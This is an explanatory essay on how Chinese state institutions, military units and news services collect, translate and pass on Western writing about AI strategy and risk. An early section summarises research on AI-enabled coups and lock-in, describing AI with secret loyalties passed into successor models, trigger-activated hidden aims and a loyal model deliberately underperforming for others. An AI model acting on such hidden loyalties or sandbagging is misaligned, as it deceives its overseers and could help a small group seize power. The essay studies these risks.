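# How the Chinese state follows and translates Western writing on AI strategy and AI risk

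## The question and the kinds of evidence

Government institutes, think tanks, technology media and bloggers in China collect what foreigners publish about artificial intelligence, translate much of it, and summarize it for officials and the public. Most large countries follow each other's technology policy in similar ways. In China, the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and the government it runs, does much of this work.

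Some of the foreign writing is official, such as a White House action plan or the European Union's AI Act, and Chinese officials can learn from it what a rival means to fund, restrict or forbid. Some comes from think tanks, whose researchers argue for policies that their governments have not yet adopted. The rest is mostly long essays about AI systems that do not exist yet, often by people who have worked at the companies trying to build them. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff 2026) samples four of these. "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner, calls for an American "Manhattan Project" for AI. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario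 of a race between the United States and China. "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, discusses the dangers of powerful AI and possible defences. All four discuss the rivalry between the two countries, and the Chinese government sometimes appears in them as the villain.

Those readers differ in what they could do with a text. Ministries and regulators draft AI rules and pay for research. CCP bodies, up to the Politburo, set the policy direction that ministries follow. The People's Liberation Army, which answers to the party, buys and commands military systems. Think tanks, many of them state-run, write advice for officials. Firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build the models. The public reads mostly through WeChat accounts, news sites and question-and-answer forums, and has little formal say in policy. A hundred thousand people opening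 a summary on WeChat is very different from one Politburo member reading a two-page memo, and outsiders can count only the WeChat readers.

A small number of foreign researchers study how AI could let those who hold power keep it permanently. They publish to prevent that, but people who would like to bring it about can read their work too.

### Coups and lock-in

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of human supporters. AI-enabled lock-in is a condition in which AI lets a person, group or regime hold power for a very long time with little chance of removal. Either can happen without the other. Plotters may take a capital and lose it within a month, and a government that has ruled for decades could reach lock-in without a coup. The distinction matters for China, where the CCP has governed since 1949 and its leaders already hold power.

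The fullest treatment of coups is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Davidson and his colleagues start from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI that could do all of their work would remove this check. The report considers systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and can run robots that replace soldiers and labourers. To show how large such a workforce might be, it divides the computing power its writers expect the biggest AI company to have by 2030, about 10²³ operations per second, by estimates of what a human brain uses, which run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The result is between one million and ten billion AI copies, each working around the clock. This assumes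 that AI will by then match the brain's efficiency, and nobody knows whether it will.

Davidson and colleagues then name three things that would raise the risk of a coup. One is AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leader alone. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a legitimate reason to ask that military AI follow presidential orders. Rules for when a machine should refuse are also hard to write in advance, because laws, orders and norms conflict. In a war or a pandemic, officials may deploy systems before anyone has settled those rules.

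Another is AI with secret loyalties, which appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to create it. Once AI systems do most of the company's research, the executive could tell one generation of models to build a hidden loyalty into the next, and so on, until a compromised model reaches the army. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until a trigger appears, though as of 2025 such deception was crude and easy to find. Davidson and colleagues concede that detection methods will improve too, but fear that auditors will have weaker AI, or less access to the model's internals and training data, than the company they are auditing.

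The remaining factor is exclusive access to AI that would help with a coup. Rising costs, faster progress at whichever project first automates its own research, and government centralisation could all reduce the number of leading projects. Within a project, automation could reduce the number of employees with access to the best model. Part of this has already happened. Before releasing a model with much stronger hacking abilities, Anthropic ran a scheme called Glasswing to strengthen the defences of critical organisations. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, calls the scheme a useful precedent but says it also leaves a few private actors to decide who can prepare against potentially state-scale threats.

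The three factors reinforce one another. Openly loyal AI researchers could plant secret loyalties. A leader with the best AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army. A secretly loyal model could help its master fully while deliberately underperforming for everyone else.

Only part of this carries over to a one-party state. Davidson and colleagues say that advanced AI could be used to seize power over an autocracy as well as a democracy, and that an autocrat could consolidate power with the same techniques that erode a democracy, such as replacing officials with loyal AI and undermining opponents. Their safeguards, however, assume a democratic state. Their first factor, AI loyal to one leader, also applies differently in China, where the army already owes its loyalty to the party as a matter of doctrine. The party has some hundred million members and many factions, so generals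 and officials still have some room to decide what loyalty to it requires, and machines loyal to one leader would remove that room.

For the longer-term claim, the main text is an earlier paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). Here AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper argues that AGI could preserve a detailed statement of somebody's values without loss, because computers can correct copying errors and store the data in many places. The record could even include whole minds, which later generations could consult about cases nobody foresaw. AGI could also staff an institution that kept pursuing those values. If some of its AI systems drifted with experience, the institution could start a fresh copy with the original values for each important decision,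 or take a majority vote among many copies. If most of the world's economic and military powers jointly founded such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They consider the argument solid on storing values and defending a dominant institution, but they are less sure that anyone can align AI with a chosen set of values and keep it aligned. They do not treat all lock-in as bad, since people might want to make basic rights or democratic voting permanent.

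Two of their points apply directly to a regime already in power. They list things that have brought states down, including foreign intervention, internal revolt and the death of leaders, and ask which of these threats would remain after AGI. The evidence they cite on the death of leaders is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. They also observe that a dominant government could make its rule permanent gradually. It might invest enough to feel safe for a few decades, then use those decades to invest more, without ever having decided to rule for ever.

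However, controlling a single country falls well short of the condition in the third step. Davidson and colleagues accept that outsiders could prevent the lock-in if coup leaders held only one state, unless non-interference treaties were also locked in.

### Why publishing could backfire

*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar 2025), an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains why such power would be hard to reverse. If machines do the work and the fighting, strikes and uprisings become less effective. A government run by AI could also go on enforcing a dictator's values after the dictator dies. Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem.

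The same article is unusually frank about the risks of publishing. Work against concentrated power could "directly give power seeking actors ideas" by spreading information on how small groups might gain control. It could also provoke opposition from those who stand to gain, or start a scramble in which people who believe that everyone else is grabbing power try to grab it first. Hadshar advises using less adversarial language and preferring work that is hard to misuse. Transparency rules and audits of AI models would be of little use to a would-be autocrat compared with detailed models of the threat. By that test, the coup report, which Hadshar co-wrote, is among the easier work to misuse, because besides its safeguards it describes four ways in which somebody could turn military AI against a government, with short fictional scenarios for several of them.

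AI researchers had already faced the general form of this problem. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) examines whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would stop them, and describes a field divided over whether to limit disclosure of code and results or actively promote openness. Code is a simpler case because someone who downloads a program can run it the same day, whereas a reader of an essay on lock-in would still need the AI, chips, robots and obedient bureaucracy to bring it about.

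The worry depends mostly on whether the reader learns something new. A leadership with an army, a police force and a large censorship system hardly needs foreign researchers to explain that obedient machines would be useful. Less obvious ideas, such as models that pass on a hidden loyalty or making a regime permanent step by step, might take longer to occur to an official, and a foreign report gives an ambitious adviser something respectable to cite. But the warning works only if it reaches the people who would resist, because they have to know what to look for. Davidson and colleagues also hope, in part, that a broad consensus would lead powerful people to keep each other in check. A party leader who reads about secret loyalties has grounds to distrust the firms that supply the army. Secrecy would keep the argument from cautious people as well as ambitious ones, and the ambitious are more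 likely to think of it on their own.

All of this supposes that the relevant people in China read such work, which is a question of fact.

### From available to acted on

The evidence comes in five grades, from weakest to strongest: a text is available in China, someone has translated it, the translation has circulated, a Chinese writer has cited the text, or someone has acted on it. Uptake, in the strict sense, means that a foreign text changed what a reader wrote, advised or decided. Only evidence at the top of this scale reliably shows uptake, and most of what outsiders can see is near the bottom.

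The availability of a Western text in China is very weak evidence of interest in it, because Chinese readers can reach an enormous amount of foreign text that will never be translated. Many Chinese AI researchers read English, so an untranslated text may still have readers there.

A translation shows that a person or institution thought a text worth translating. It does not show that anyone read the translation, which may also be incomplete. Duff found that the financial news provider Wall Street News published a nearly complete Chinese version of Amodei's essay that omitted the paragraph singling out the CCP as a threat but kept the general discussion of how authoritarians might misuse AI. A count of translations would include this version without recording the omission.

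Circulation figures count how many times people opened a page but give almost no information about who they were, so even a million views would not show whether any AI official in Beijing had opened it. For restricted documents, a distribution list may show exactly who received a report, but nothing shows how much of it they read.

Citation is better evidence because it ties a text to a named writer, but it rarely shows whether the source changed the argument. A scholar may quote an American essay to refute it, or as proof that Washington is racing and China must too. An official may add a foreign reference to a policy that the ministry settled on months earlier.

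It is hardest to establish that Western writing led the Chinese state to act. A Chinese regulation may resemble a foreign proposal because both respond to the same problem, or because the drafters got the idea from a Chinese scholar who had it independently. Timing alone is weak evidence of influence. Distinctive borrowed wording is stronger evidence, and testimony from someone who took part in the drafting is the strongest, though such testimony seldom becomes public in China.

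A text can also reach officials without appearing in public. Chinese institutions write internal reference reports (*neican*) for officials only, and publish some translations for internal circulation (*neibu*), which only approved readers may see. An analyst could summarise an English report on AI and political power in a memo to a minister without any Chinese version appearing online. A lack of public media coverage is therefore weak evidence about what officials have read, and lively public discussion is only slightly better. Duff gathered more than 60 Chinese sources on the four essays, nearly all of them media pieces and online posts, and suggests that the commentators behind them may have significant influence over policymakers. Duff infers this from research on how foreign debates enter Chinese AI regulation, but traces no case in which one of the four essays changed an official's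 mind.

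## How foreign AI documents are collected and translated

Finding and translating foreign documents is a profession in China, with its own institutes, journals and graduate degrees. The field, called science and technology intelligence, is the state's organised collection and analysis of foreign technical and policy material, mostly from open sources. It is decades older than any country's AI policy, and its founders designed the system mainly for technical papers, patents and industrial standards. The system now also takes in AI strategies published in Washington or London.

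### Origins and size

In 1956 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a twelve-year science plan. Article 57 called for prompt reports on scientific advances at home and abroad, so that Chinese researchers could absorb them and avoid repeating others' work. *中国式现代化视角下科技情报事业发展思考* (Lin and Zeng, 2024), a Chinese journal article on the future of the country's scientific and technical information system, traces the proposal to the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who had returned to a country with a weak scientific base and a Western blockade against it. A national institute opened the same year. In 1958 the government issued a policy that set the system's tasks, and the institute became the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), the system's central body. Some accounts therefore date the system to 1956 and others to 1958.

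It grew quickly, and by 1966 it offered users 11,000 foreign periodicals, more than five million foreign patents, and half a million research reports, government publications, theses and similar documents, according to *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (Hannas, Mulvenon and Puglisi, 2013). A branch of ISTIC in Chongqing, at the centre of a military research district, translated hundreds of thousands of technical documents. The programmes that benefited included those for nuclear weapons, satellites and military computers. The Cultural Revolution halted most of this work, and the national planning meetings did not resume until 1975. In 1989 the State Science and Technology Commission reorganised the system around five national centres. ISTIC covered engineering, and the others covered natural science, military technology, patents and standards. Ministries, provinces and cities ran their own institutes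 below them.

Nobody outside China has a firm count of the people who do this work. Hannas and Chang, in a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, put it at some 100,000, including collectors, analysts and field operatives. Hannas (2023), in *Testimony before the House Committee on the Judiciary*, put it above 100,000. The report's executive summary and the opening of the testimony both give the number without showing how it was calculated.

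The Chinese workforce counts that Hannas, Mulvenon and Puglisi collected depend heavily on the definition used. In 1985 the 412 main institutes employed a little over 25,000 people. Miao Qihao, a former director of ISTIC's Shanghai branch, reached 60,000 by adding some 3,000 small units inside companies and laboratories. In 2005 the science ministry counted only 15,782 people in 353 institutes. A total near 100,000 is plausible only if it includes a great many people outside the official institutes, and probably few of those read foreign policy papers. Hannas, a former CIA officer, was also urging the United States to build its own monitoring centre, and a large Chinese workforce helped his case.

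The word for what these people handle, *qingbao*, is a further difficulty because it can mean either "information" or "intelligence". Hannas and Chang suggest that this may help explain why Chinese agencies turn to open sources first, while American agencies use them to support secret reporting. Paladini (2016) adds that Chinese usage puts more stress on knowledge as a means to action than the Western idea of intelligence as analysed information does.

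Chinese writers can distinguish intelligence from information when they wish to. In 1992, as many institutes turned from serving research to serving the economy, the system's official name replaced *qingbao* with *xinxi*, the ordinary word for information. A year earlier, Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, who trained military collectors, had complained about colleagues who treated the two as the same thing. Their manual's chapter *National Defense S&T Intelligence Sources Discussed* defines intelligence as the knowledge needed to solve a specific problem, and information as the raw material from which people extract it. The broad word *qingbao* does hide differences between jobs. The 100,000 "intelligence workers" probably include many people whom an English speaker would call librarians, although Hannas, Mulvenon and Puglisi stress that these libraries work for the government and together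 with the people who use the results.

### How a document moves through the system

Huo and Wang's manual, a 361-page book based on a graduate course, is the most detailed account of how collection is done. One reviewer nicknamed it "China's Spy Guide", though it deals only with open sources. It predates the web, and it describes how collection should work more fully than how it actually worked.

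Whether a Chinese unit collects a foreign report on military AI depends partly on the unit's rank. A unit that serves the State Council is supposed to consider the whole field, and one inside a research institute only its own speciality. In the chapter on collection, *Methods and Techniques of Obtaining Information*, Huo and Wang distinguish two ways of choosing material. Under directed collection, a unit takes everything a given source produces, such as the reports of a "London International Strategic Research Institute", presumably the International Institute for Strategic Studies. A report on military AI from that institute would arrive without anyone having asked for it. Under assigned-subject collection, a customer names a topic and the collector looks for whatever fits. The same report would arrive only if a customer had shown an interest in military AI.

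Huo and Wang want more collecting done on assignment, because indiscriminate collecting fills storerooms with paper that nobody uses. They also want collectors to anticipate demand, because customers' problems tend to arise suddenly. For years, they write, most collectors had waited for requests.

Next the unit has to obtain the text. In 1991 this usually meant buying it, and the cost of foreign documents was rising by 15 to 20 percent a year while budgets stayed fixed. If another unit already had a copy, a collector could record where it was instead of buying another. Collectors also learned things in person at conferences and technical exchanges. Huo and Wang thought conversation was much faster than print, since finished research took two or three years to appear, and speakers often mentioned details that never reached the paper. Most think tank reports are now free to download, and a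 web crawler, a program that visits sites and copies what it finds, can fetch one on the day it appears.

The report then has to be translated into Chinese, in full or as an abstract. Chinese researchers were experimenting with machine translation before 1978, but people continued to do much of the work by hand. *Private Eyes* (Haver, 2023), a study for the security company Recorded Future, summarises a September 2020 tender from a unit linked to the Academy of Military Science, the army's main research academy. According to the tender, staff browsed Chinese and foreign websites, pasted or downloaded what they wanted, and translated it themselves. The unit wanted crawlers, machine translation and language-processing software to take over everything from collecting online material to translating and analysing it. The tender does not show whether the resulting system worked.

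A translation is only modest evidence of interest, and machine translation makes that evidence weaker. A unit with good software can translate an entire website and decide later what to read, so an outsider who finds a Chinese text in a restricted database may learn little more than that the original was online.

An analyst then looks for whatever bears on the customer's question. In Huo and Wang's terms, this is when information becomes intelligence. Much of the original can be lost at this step. A long argument about who should control military AI, for example, might become two lines in a survey of foreign drone programmes. Under reform proposals from around 2000, open-source staff would also act as a think tank for the party and government, supplying top leaders with information and taking part in policymaking.

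Lin and Zeng, two specialists writing in 2024, go further. They propose training large language models on the system's specialist vocabularies and catalogues, so that users could ask questions and get generated answers instead of lists of documents. They also want software that automatically scans policy papers, news and research, warns of developments and shows officials the likely results of a decision. Their proposal does not show what any ministry had installed. An official using such tools might never learn which foreign author a point came from.

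The finished product, sometimes an internal reference report, goes to a customer such as a weapons designer, a ministry or a leadership body. Collectors are then supposed to ask whether it was useful and adjust what they gather next. Hannas and Chang describe a system that puts great weight on metrics and on dealings with customers. Huo and Wang agree on the principle, but admit that following up is hard and that collectors easily neglect it. When they do, even the unit that sent a report cannot tell whether anyone read it.

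### American AI reports

Chinese government organisations routinely translate, circulate and analyse American government and think tank reports on AI, Gregory Allen concluded in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. His report is the best first-hand evidence of this practice. Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018, attending diplomatic, military and business conferences and meeting foreign ministry officials, heads of military AI research organisations, government think tank experts and company executives.

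Allen gives two reasons for this. The officials he met had detailed and up-to-date knowledge of AI developments in the United States, and Chinese government reports on AI often cited American national security think tanks. The citations are stronger evidence because anyone can check them, while an official might have learned about American AI from a newspaper. Allen describes a habit, but he does not measure how many American reports Chinese bodies translated or show that any of them changed a decision. Tracing a particular case would require the title of the American report, the institute that translated it, the date, and some sign of who received it.

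Allen warned that any generalisation about so large and varied a leadership would oversimplify. His sample was probably also better informed than most, since officials who attend international conferences and talk to visiting Americans are likely to follow foreign debates more closely than their colleagues. He wrote before the recent essays on superintelligence, and found interest in official strategies and national security analysis. That interest may well have grown since, but his report is not evidence that it extends to more speculative work.

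Some of what Allen heard resembles the foreign discussion. China's 2017 national AI plan notes that the main developed countries were making AI a major strategy. In September 2018 a government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, urged Beijing to avoid AI arms races with other countries. A scholar at an army think tank privately favoured something like arms control for AI in cybersecurity and military robots, but thought it would be unusually difficult because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor. American analysts were making similar points at the time. Chinese experts could have taken these points from translations or reached them independently, and Allen does not try to settle which.

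Allen did not present the translating as sinister. He advised American policymakers to become equally good at translating and circulating Chinese writing on AI.

### Military collection

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) runs its own collection effort, and its units leave a public record when they buy material from outside suppliers. Haver built a data set of 50 projects from PLA and defence industry procurement notices published between January 2019 and January 2023. The buyers included parts of the Joint Staff Department, which handles command and intelligence for the Central Military Commission, as well as the army, navy and air force, the Academy of Military Science and the National University of Defense Technology. They bought databases, research services, satellite data and some foreign documents in the original.

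Most of the subjects are predictable for an army, such as American and German tanks, unmanned vehicles, and the equipment and operational concepts of the US Marine Corps. They also include foreign think tanks and foreign research on AI, which is good evidence that PLA units are willing to pay for material on both. It is weaker evidence that officers read any particular American argument about AI in war, because a contract to track a think tank doesn't show which reports arrived or what anyone thought of them.

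In some of its own writing, the Chinese military draws lessons from foreign events rather than foreign texts. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Allen reports that some months later, a publication from the Central Military Commission's joint operations command centre argued that the match had shown the potential of AI in combat command and decision-making.

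The clearest example of someone using foreign documents concerns intelligence work rather than AI. In 2022, a lecturer and doctoral candidate at the PLA's National Defense University published a paper arguing that China needed common standards for military open-source collection, and repeatedly cited American and NATO regulations, standards and handbooks in support. These citations don't show whether the PLA adopted the idea.

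A 2020 paper from Unit 31008 of the Joint Staff Department describes what commanders can learn from open material. At the tactical level, they learn about weapons and deployments, and at the campaign level, about an opponent's intentions and organisation. At the strategic level, they learn about military strategy, political trends, and social and economic factors. American writing about who would win an AI race, or how states might deter each other from building powerful systems, could easily fit into the strategic category.

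Some of this work now goes to companies. In 2019 researchers at the University of International Relations, which is allegedly affiliated with China's civilian intelligence ministry, recommended outsourcing and buying on the market where the government's own technology fell short. Haver profiles private firms that sell to the military, including DataExa and Knowfar, which supply platforms and databases, and Techxcope, which supplies research and analysis. A foreign paper on AI might therefore reach an officer through a commercial database without going through a state translator, and a count of state translations would miss it.

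Haver cautions that academic papers and articles in military newspapers show how people inside these institutions think, but do not necessarily represent official policy. She describes many of her conclusions as "very likely" rather than established. The PLA also tries to stop foreigners from collecting information from Chinese publications. In 2020 the deputy head of a department at its news centre warned that careless reports in Chinese media were giving away military secrets. American think tanks, whose publications are almost all open to the PLA, have to infer from tenders what it reads.

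### Volume, incentives and subject matter

The oldest complaint about the system is that it collects more than it can use. When the State Science and Technology Commission reorganised the system in 1989, it found surplus and duplicate documents in some regions and shortages in others, and staff still did most of the handling by hand. Huo and Wang report that every unit endorsed a slogan about less redundancy and more sharing, with little result. In 2024 Lin and Zeng still described institutes as isolated islands of information, with overlapping platforms and similar products, whose users had too much information and too little knowledge. Researchers at a state-owned defence electronics group wrote in 2017 that manual processing could no longer keep up with the material on the web, and proposed software to collect pages and identify topics. Automation may not help much, because if software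 translates everything, there will still be a shortage of people who can judge what matters.

Incentives make this worse, because under the older practice a unit's standing rested on how much it had gathered, and it could leave the material for customers to find. No central office can stop two institutes from translating the same American report, because in the late 1990s the government abolished the body that administered the system. Lin and Zeng want it restored. Staffing is also a problem at provincial institutes, where the study *关于科技情报机构人才队伍建设与发展的思考* found that employees were ageing and that new ones were hard to recruit and keep.

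This is hard to reconcile with Hannas and Chang's description of a confident, professional, centrally directed system that is well ahead of its American counterpart. The accounts differ partly because the American authors are arguing for a new agency at home and have reason to stress the system's strengths, while the Chinese authors want reform and money and have reason to stress its failings. The two descriptions could also both be true if national plans set priorities for thousands of offices but nobody checks whether those offices duplicate one another's work.

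Subject matter is the more serious limit on collecting writing about AI and political power. None of the five national centres set up in 1989 had politics or law as its field. In *科技自立自强背景下的科技支撑人才需求分析*, Zhang, Li and colleagues found from ISTIC's job advertisements that it wanted experts in particular technical fields. Science officers in Chinese embassies and consulates show a similar preference for technical subjects. CSET's *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* analysed 642 reports that they filed between 2015 and 2020, which assessed foreign companies, universities and researchers as possible partners for Chinese firms. The defence electronics researchers' software identified topics such as the deployment of American missile defences in South Korea. An event like that produces many similar news stories for a program to find, but an argument that AI could keep a ruling group in power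 for ever might appear in a single long paper.

The bias is not absolute, since Zhang and colleagues also found a demand for people who could study technology strategy. *关于新时代我国科技情报工作发展的思考*, another Chinese proposal for reform, calls for more research on science policy and national strategy, and Lin and Zeng want the system to gather more think tank material. A White House AI plan clearly fits that remit. A technical paper on hiding loyalties inside a model probably does too, since an analyst could file it under AI security. A report on how such models might be used to seize a state is harder to classify. A collector would have little reason to look for it unless its publisher was on a unit's standing list or a customer asked about the subject, and the state built this system mostly for engineers.

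## Translations and reports restricted to officials

Besides the work of technical institutes, officials read foreign material from Xinhua, the state news agency, which since the early 1950s has written some of its news for the public and some for officials. Schoenhals (1985), in *Elite Information in China*, reconstructed the restricted service from party documents, because few if any foreigners had seen its main bulletin. He found that in 1956 Liu Shaoqi, one of the party's top leaders, told the agency's managers that a story could be true and still unsuitable for print. If publishing it would help the enemy, journalists should report it internally.

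### News for the leadership

The main bulletin is *Neibu Cankao*, or Internal Reference, which by 1985 came out twice a day. Schoenhals estimated that it had 1,000 to 2,000 readers, drawing partly on Chinese informants whose reliability he could not check. The rules for it that the party's Central Committee gave Xinhua in 1953 still applied. Reporters had to cover how party policies were working in the provinces, what different social groups thought, natural disasters, and the activities of "counter-revolutionaries". They could give facts but no opinions or recommendations. In a 1979 dispatch, for example, reporters told the leadership that crowds around the north-western city of Yinchuan were asking the gods for medicine, and that 28 trucks had carried people to burn incense on a single evening. The editors blamed a lack of doctors and clinics.

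The rules also let reporters send material about low-level party committees directly to Beijing, but they had to show reports on a provincial committee's failings to a responsible official on that committee first. If the committee objected, the reporter could still send the report with the committee's view attached. A digest of a foreign essay doesn't criticize a provincial committee, so it should meet less resistance on its way to senior officials.

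The political scientist Martin Dimitrov offers an explanation for this attention to domestic affairs. Dictators find it hard to learn who is unhappy, and so to know when to make concessions and when to use force. According to a summary of his book *Dictatorship and Information* by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, Dimitrov argues that communist regimes became skilled at measuring dissent through the party, state security and internal journalism. In a 2023 interview with The China Project, *Martin Dimitrov on ‘Dictatorship and Information’*, he describes the internal media as classified journalism, whose reporters now follow social media as well as doing traditional reporting. On this account, internal reports mainly inform leaders about their own people, and foreign essays on AI compete for leaders' attention with reports of strikes, floods and corruption.

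Foreign news has its own bulletins. Reference News (*Cankao Xiaoxi*), a digest of translated reports from the foreign press, existed by 1953. Its circulation was 2,000 until 1957, when it jumped to 400,000. A paper with that many readers was unsuitable for sensitive material, and Schoenhals guessed that Xinhua started a more restricted bulletin of translations, Reference Materials (*Cankao Ziliao*), for the original small audience. The earliest issue he had found dates from November 1957. Mao Zedong said that he read Reference Materials and Internal Reference every day, however busy he was. This is fairly direct evidence that a Chinese leader regularly read translated foreign journalism, though it doesn't show which articles he cared about. Reference News became steadily less exclusive. It was still formally an internal paper in early 1985, when it ran a translated Japanese article complaining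 that China had too many internal materials, but today anyone can buy it.

Rudolph (1984), in *Propaganda, Legitimacy, and Information*, divided Chinese publications into "public" ones open to everybody, "domestic" ones that could not be exported, and "internal" ones. Internal publications have many grades, and access depends on rank. Xinhua's own staff, not the post office, have delivered Reference Materials to officials from the working level up. Internal Reference goes to ministers and above, and occasional reports known as "redhead reference" go to about a dozen top leaders. Xinhua also edits a weekly selection for officials as junior as township leaders. After the mid-1990s it contained very little confidential material, and readers no longer had to return their copies. The label "internal" is therefore weak evidence of a translation's importance, because the readers could be the Politburo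 or thousands of minor officials.

Xinhua has never been the only producer of internal reports for officials. The *People's Daily*, the party's official newspaper, produces an internal bulletin in which reporters may add their own opinions. In 1979 a reporter used it to argue that telling the masses more about their leaders would not confuse them, because confusion had always come from knowing too little.

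### How a report becomes an instruction

Scholars now write many of the reports. For *Dig Deep and Reach Wide*, Zhao (2022) interviewed six officials, nine scholars and three university administrators about how this happened. In 1985 the General Office of the party's Central Committee, which manages the leadership's paperwork, set up a system to gather information every day from Xinhua, provincial party offices and selected reporting points. Its staff edit the information into internal journals for the leaders. Until the early 2010s the system was largely closed to people outside the government and party. One scholar recalled that in 2013 a ministry asked her to turn one of her books into a 3,000-word report. She was busy and didn't realise that the officials wanted an internal reference report, so she told them to do it themselves.

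The party turned to academics partly because it could not rely on its own sources. Local governments obstructed reporters who tried to pass on bad news, and ministries' research institutes favoured their ministries. In 2019 universities submitted 25,805 reports to government agencies, up from 8,166 in 2011, and the agencies accepted 11,539 of them. Acceptance means only that an office took the report. One official told Zhao that tens of thousands of reports reach the General Office each year and that the "core leader" comments on a few hundred.

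A leader's written comment, called a *pishi*, gives a report its force. The leader writes directly on the document to express an attitude, approve a course of action or name the office that should handle the matter. China Media Project's *Written Comments* describes officials and their private secretaries working hard to get papers in front of superiors, because a matter becomes a priority once a leader has commented on it. The report need not go through the ministries first. In its introduction to a study by the scholar Wang Shaoguang, The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases* explains that people understand these reports to reach decision-makers through direct channels from party bodies, universities, think tanks and the media.

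What happens after a leader comments on a report depends largely on the comment's wording. One of Zhao's scholars had written two reports that received comments. On one, the leader asked for it to be sent to a named comrade and told a department to act, and an investigation began quickly. On the other, the leader only asked the relevant departments to study the report, and little happened. Zhao also describes a 2018 comment by Xi Jinping on a report by a private think tank in Shenzhen. The comment helped form the basis of the development plan for the Greater Bay Area, which covers Hong Kong, Macau and nearby cities in Guangdong. Zhao notes that private think tanks seldom have this much influence.

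The rewards are large enough to change what scholars write. Some research institutions pay up to 100,000 yuan, about a year's salary for an average Chinese academic, for a report that a member of the Politburo Standing Committee comments on. A report accepted by the party's General Office or its State Council counterpart earns 13,000 to 30,000 yuan. For promotion, a comment from the Standing Committee counts about as much as a paper in a leading international social science journal. Local officials have targets too. Yinchuan required every department to submit at least 20 reports a month. It gave 5 points for a report accepted by the city's information office, 25 for one accepted by the General Office in Beijing, and 30 for one that a central leader commented on. Some cities have sent officials to look for authors at universities in other cities.

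A professor who reads an American essay on superintelligence thus has a financial reason to turn it into a report for officials, but the report may not preserve the essay's argument. Reports usually have no more than 6,000 words and concentrate on what has happened and what officials should do. They need not review the literature or supply evidence. The General Office also takes only topics that the leaders favour and consider urgent. News that American companies are racing towards superintelligence meets those criteria easily, as does a proposal for Chinese research funding. An argument that AI might make any ruler too hard to remove fits less well, because it doesn't suggest an obvious task for a ministry.

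Zhao found that the party expects franker criticism in internal reports than in print and partly exempts them from censorship. A scholar whose report displeases a leader risks little more than never getting another comment from that leader or department. Local officials are more sensitive, and one interviewee said they might suggest avoiding certain subjects.

### Foreign books for chosen readers

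The party has also translated whole books for a restricted readership, including books by its enemies. It did this on a large scale in the early 1960s, during its ideological quarrel with the Soviet Union, and again in the early 1970s. Publishers issued political works as "grey books" and literary ones as "yellow books". Paper Republic's *Grey books and yellow books, Nazis and Trotsky* reproduces a translator's explanation that the leadership needed to read "revisionist" works to argue against them. The grey books grew out of a project to translate Leon Trotsky, whom both Moscow and Beijing regarded as a traitor to communism. In 1964 the party's translation bureau produced a volume of his "reactionary views" for a limited number of officials, and in 1980 a successor volume went on public sale under a neutral title.

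Publishers ranked foreign books by how dangerous they seemed. In a 1997 letter to the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, a former junior worker on the grey and yellow book series wrote that the grey books counted as more "reactionary" than the yellow ones, and far more so than ordinary books that had been internal only for a time, such as William Shirer's history of Nazi Germany. Volland's *Clandestine Cosmopolitanism* treats such publications as a restricted public sphere, between private reading and the open market, through which Chinese readers could reach foreign literature even in the most xenophobic years under Mao.

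Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom*, which argues that economic planning destroys liberty, appeared in Chinese in 1962. Matt Dale, who translated the Chinese edition's preface into English, notes that the book could not leave the collections of high-level institutions (Econlib 2013). In the preface, the Chinese editors called the book "full of poison" and said that academics needed it to criticise bourgeois economics. They objected to Hayek's comparison of Nazi and communist planning and claimed that Soviet experience had refuted him. They also asked readers to point out mistakes in the translation.

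Econlib's writer suspects that the 1962 publication date of the Chinese edition of *The Road to Serfdom* was deliberate, since the disasters of collective farming and the Great Leap Forward had just become plain. That may be right, but the editors could hardly have admitted it at the time, so a hostile preface is poor evidence of their motives either way. It is also unclear how many copies they printed. NeoDB, a user-compiled catalogue, lists the Commercial Press edition of 1962 and another mainland edition from 1997. If the catalogue is complete, mainland readers waited 35 years for a new edition.

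*The New Class*, by the former Yugoslav vice-president Milovan Djilas, is closer to the subject of lasting power. It argues that communist officials had become a ruling class through their control of state property. Accounts usually date the restricted Chinese edition to 1963, but that date needs checking against a copy, and the print run is uncertain.

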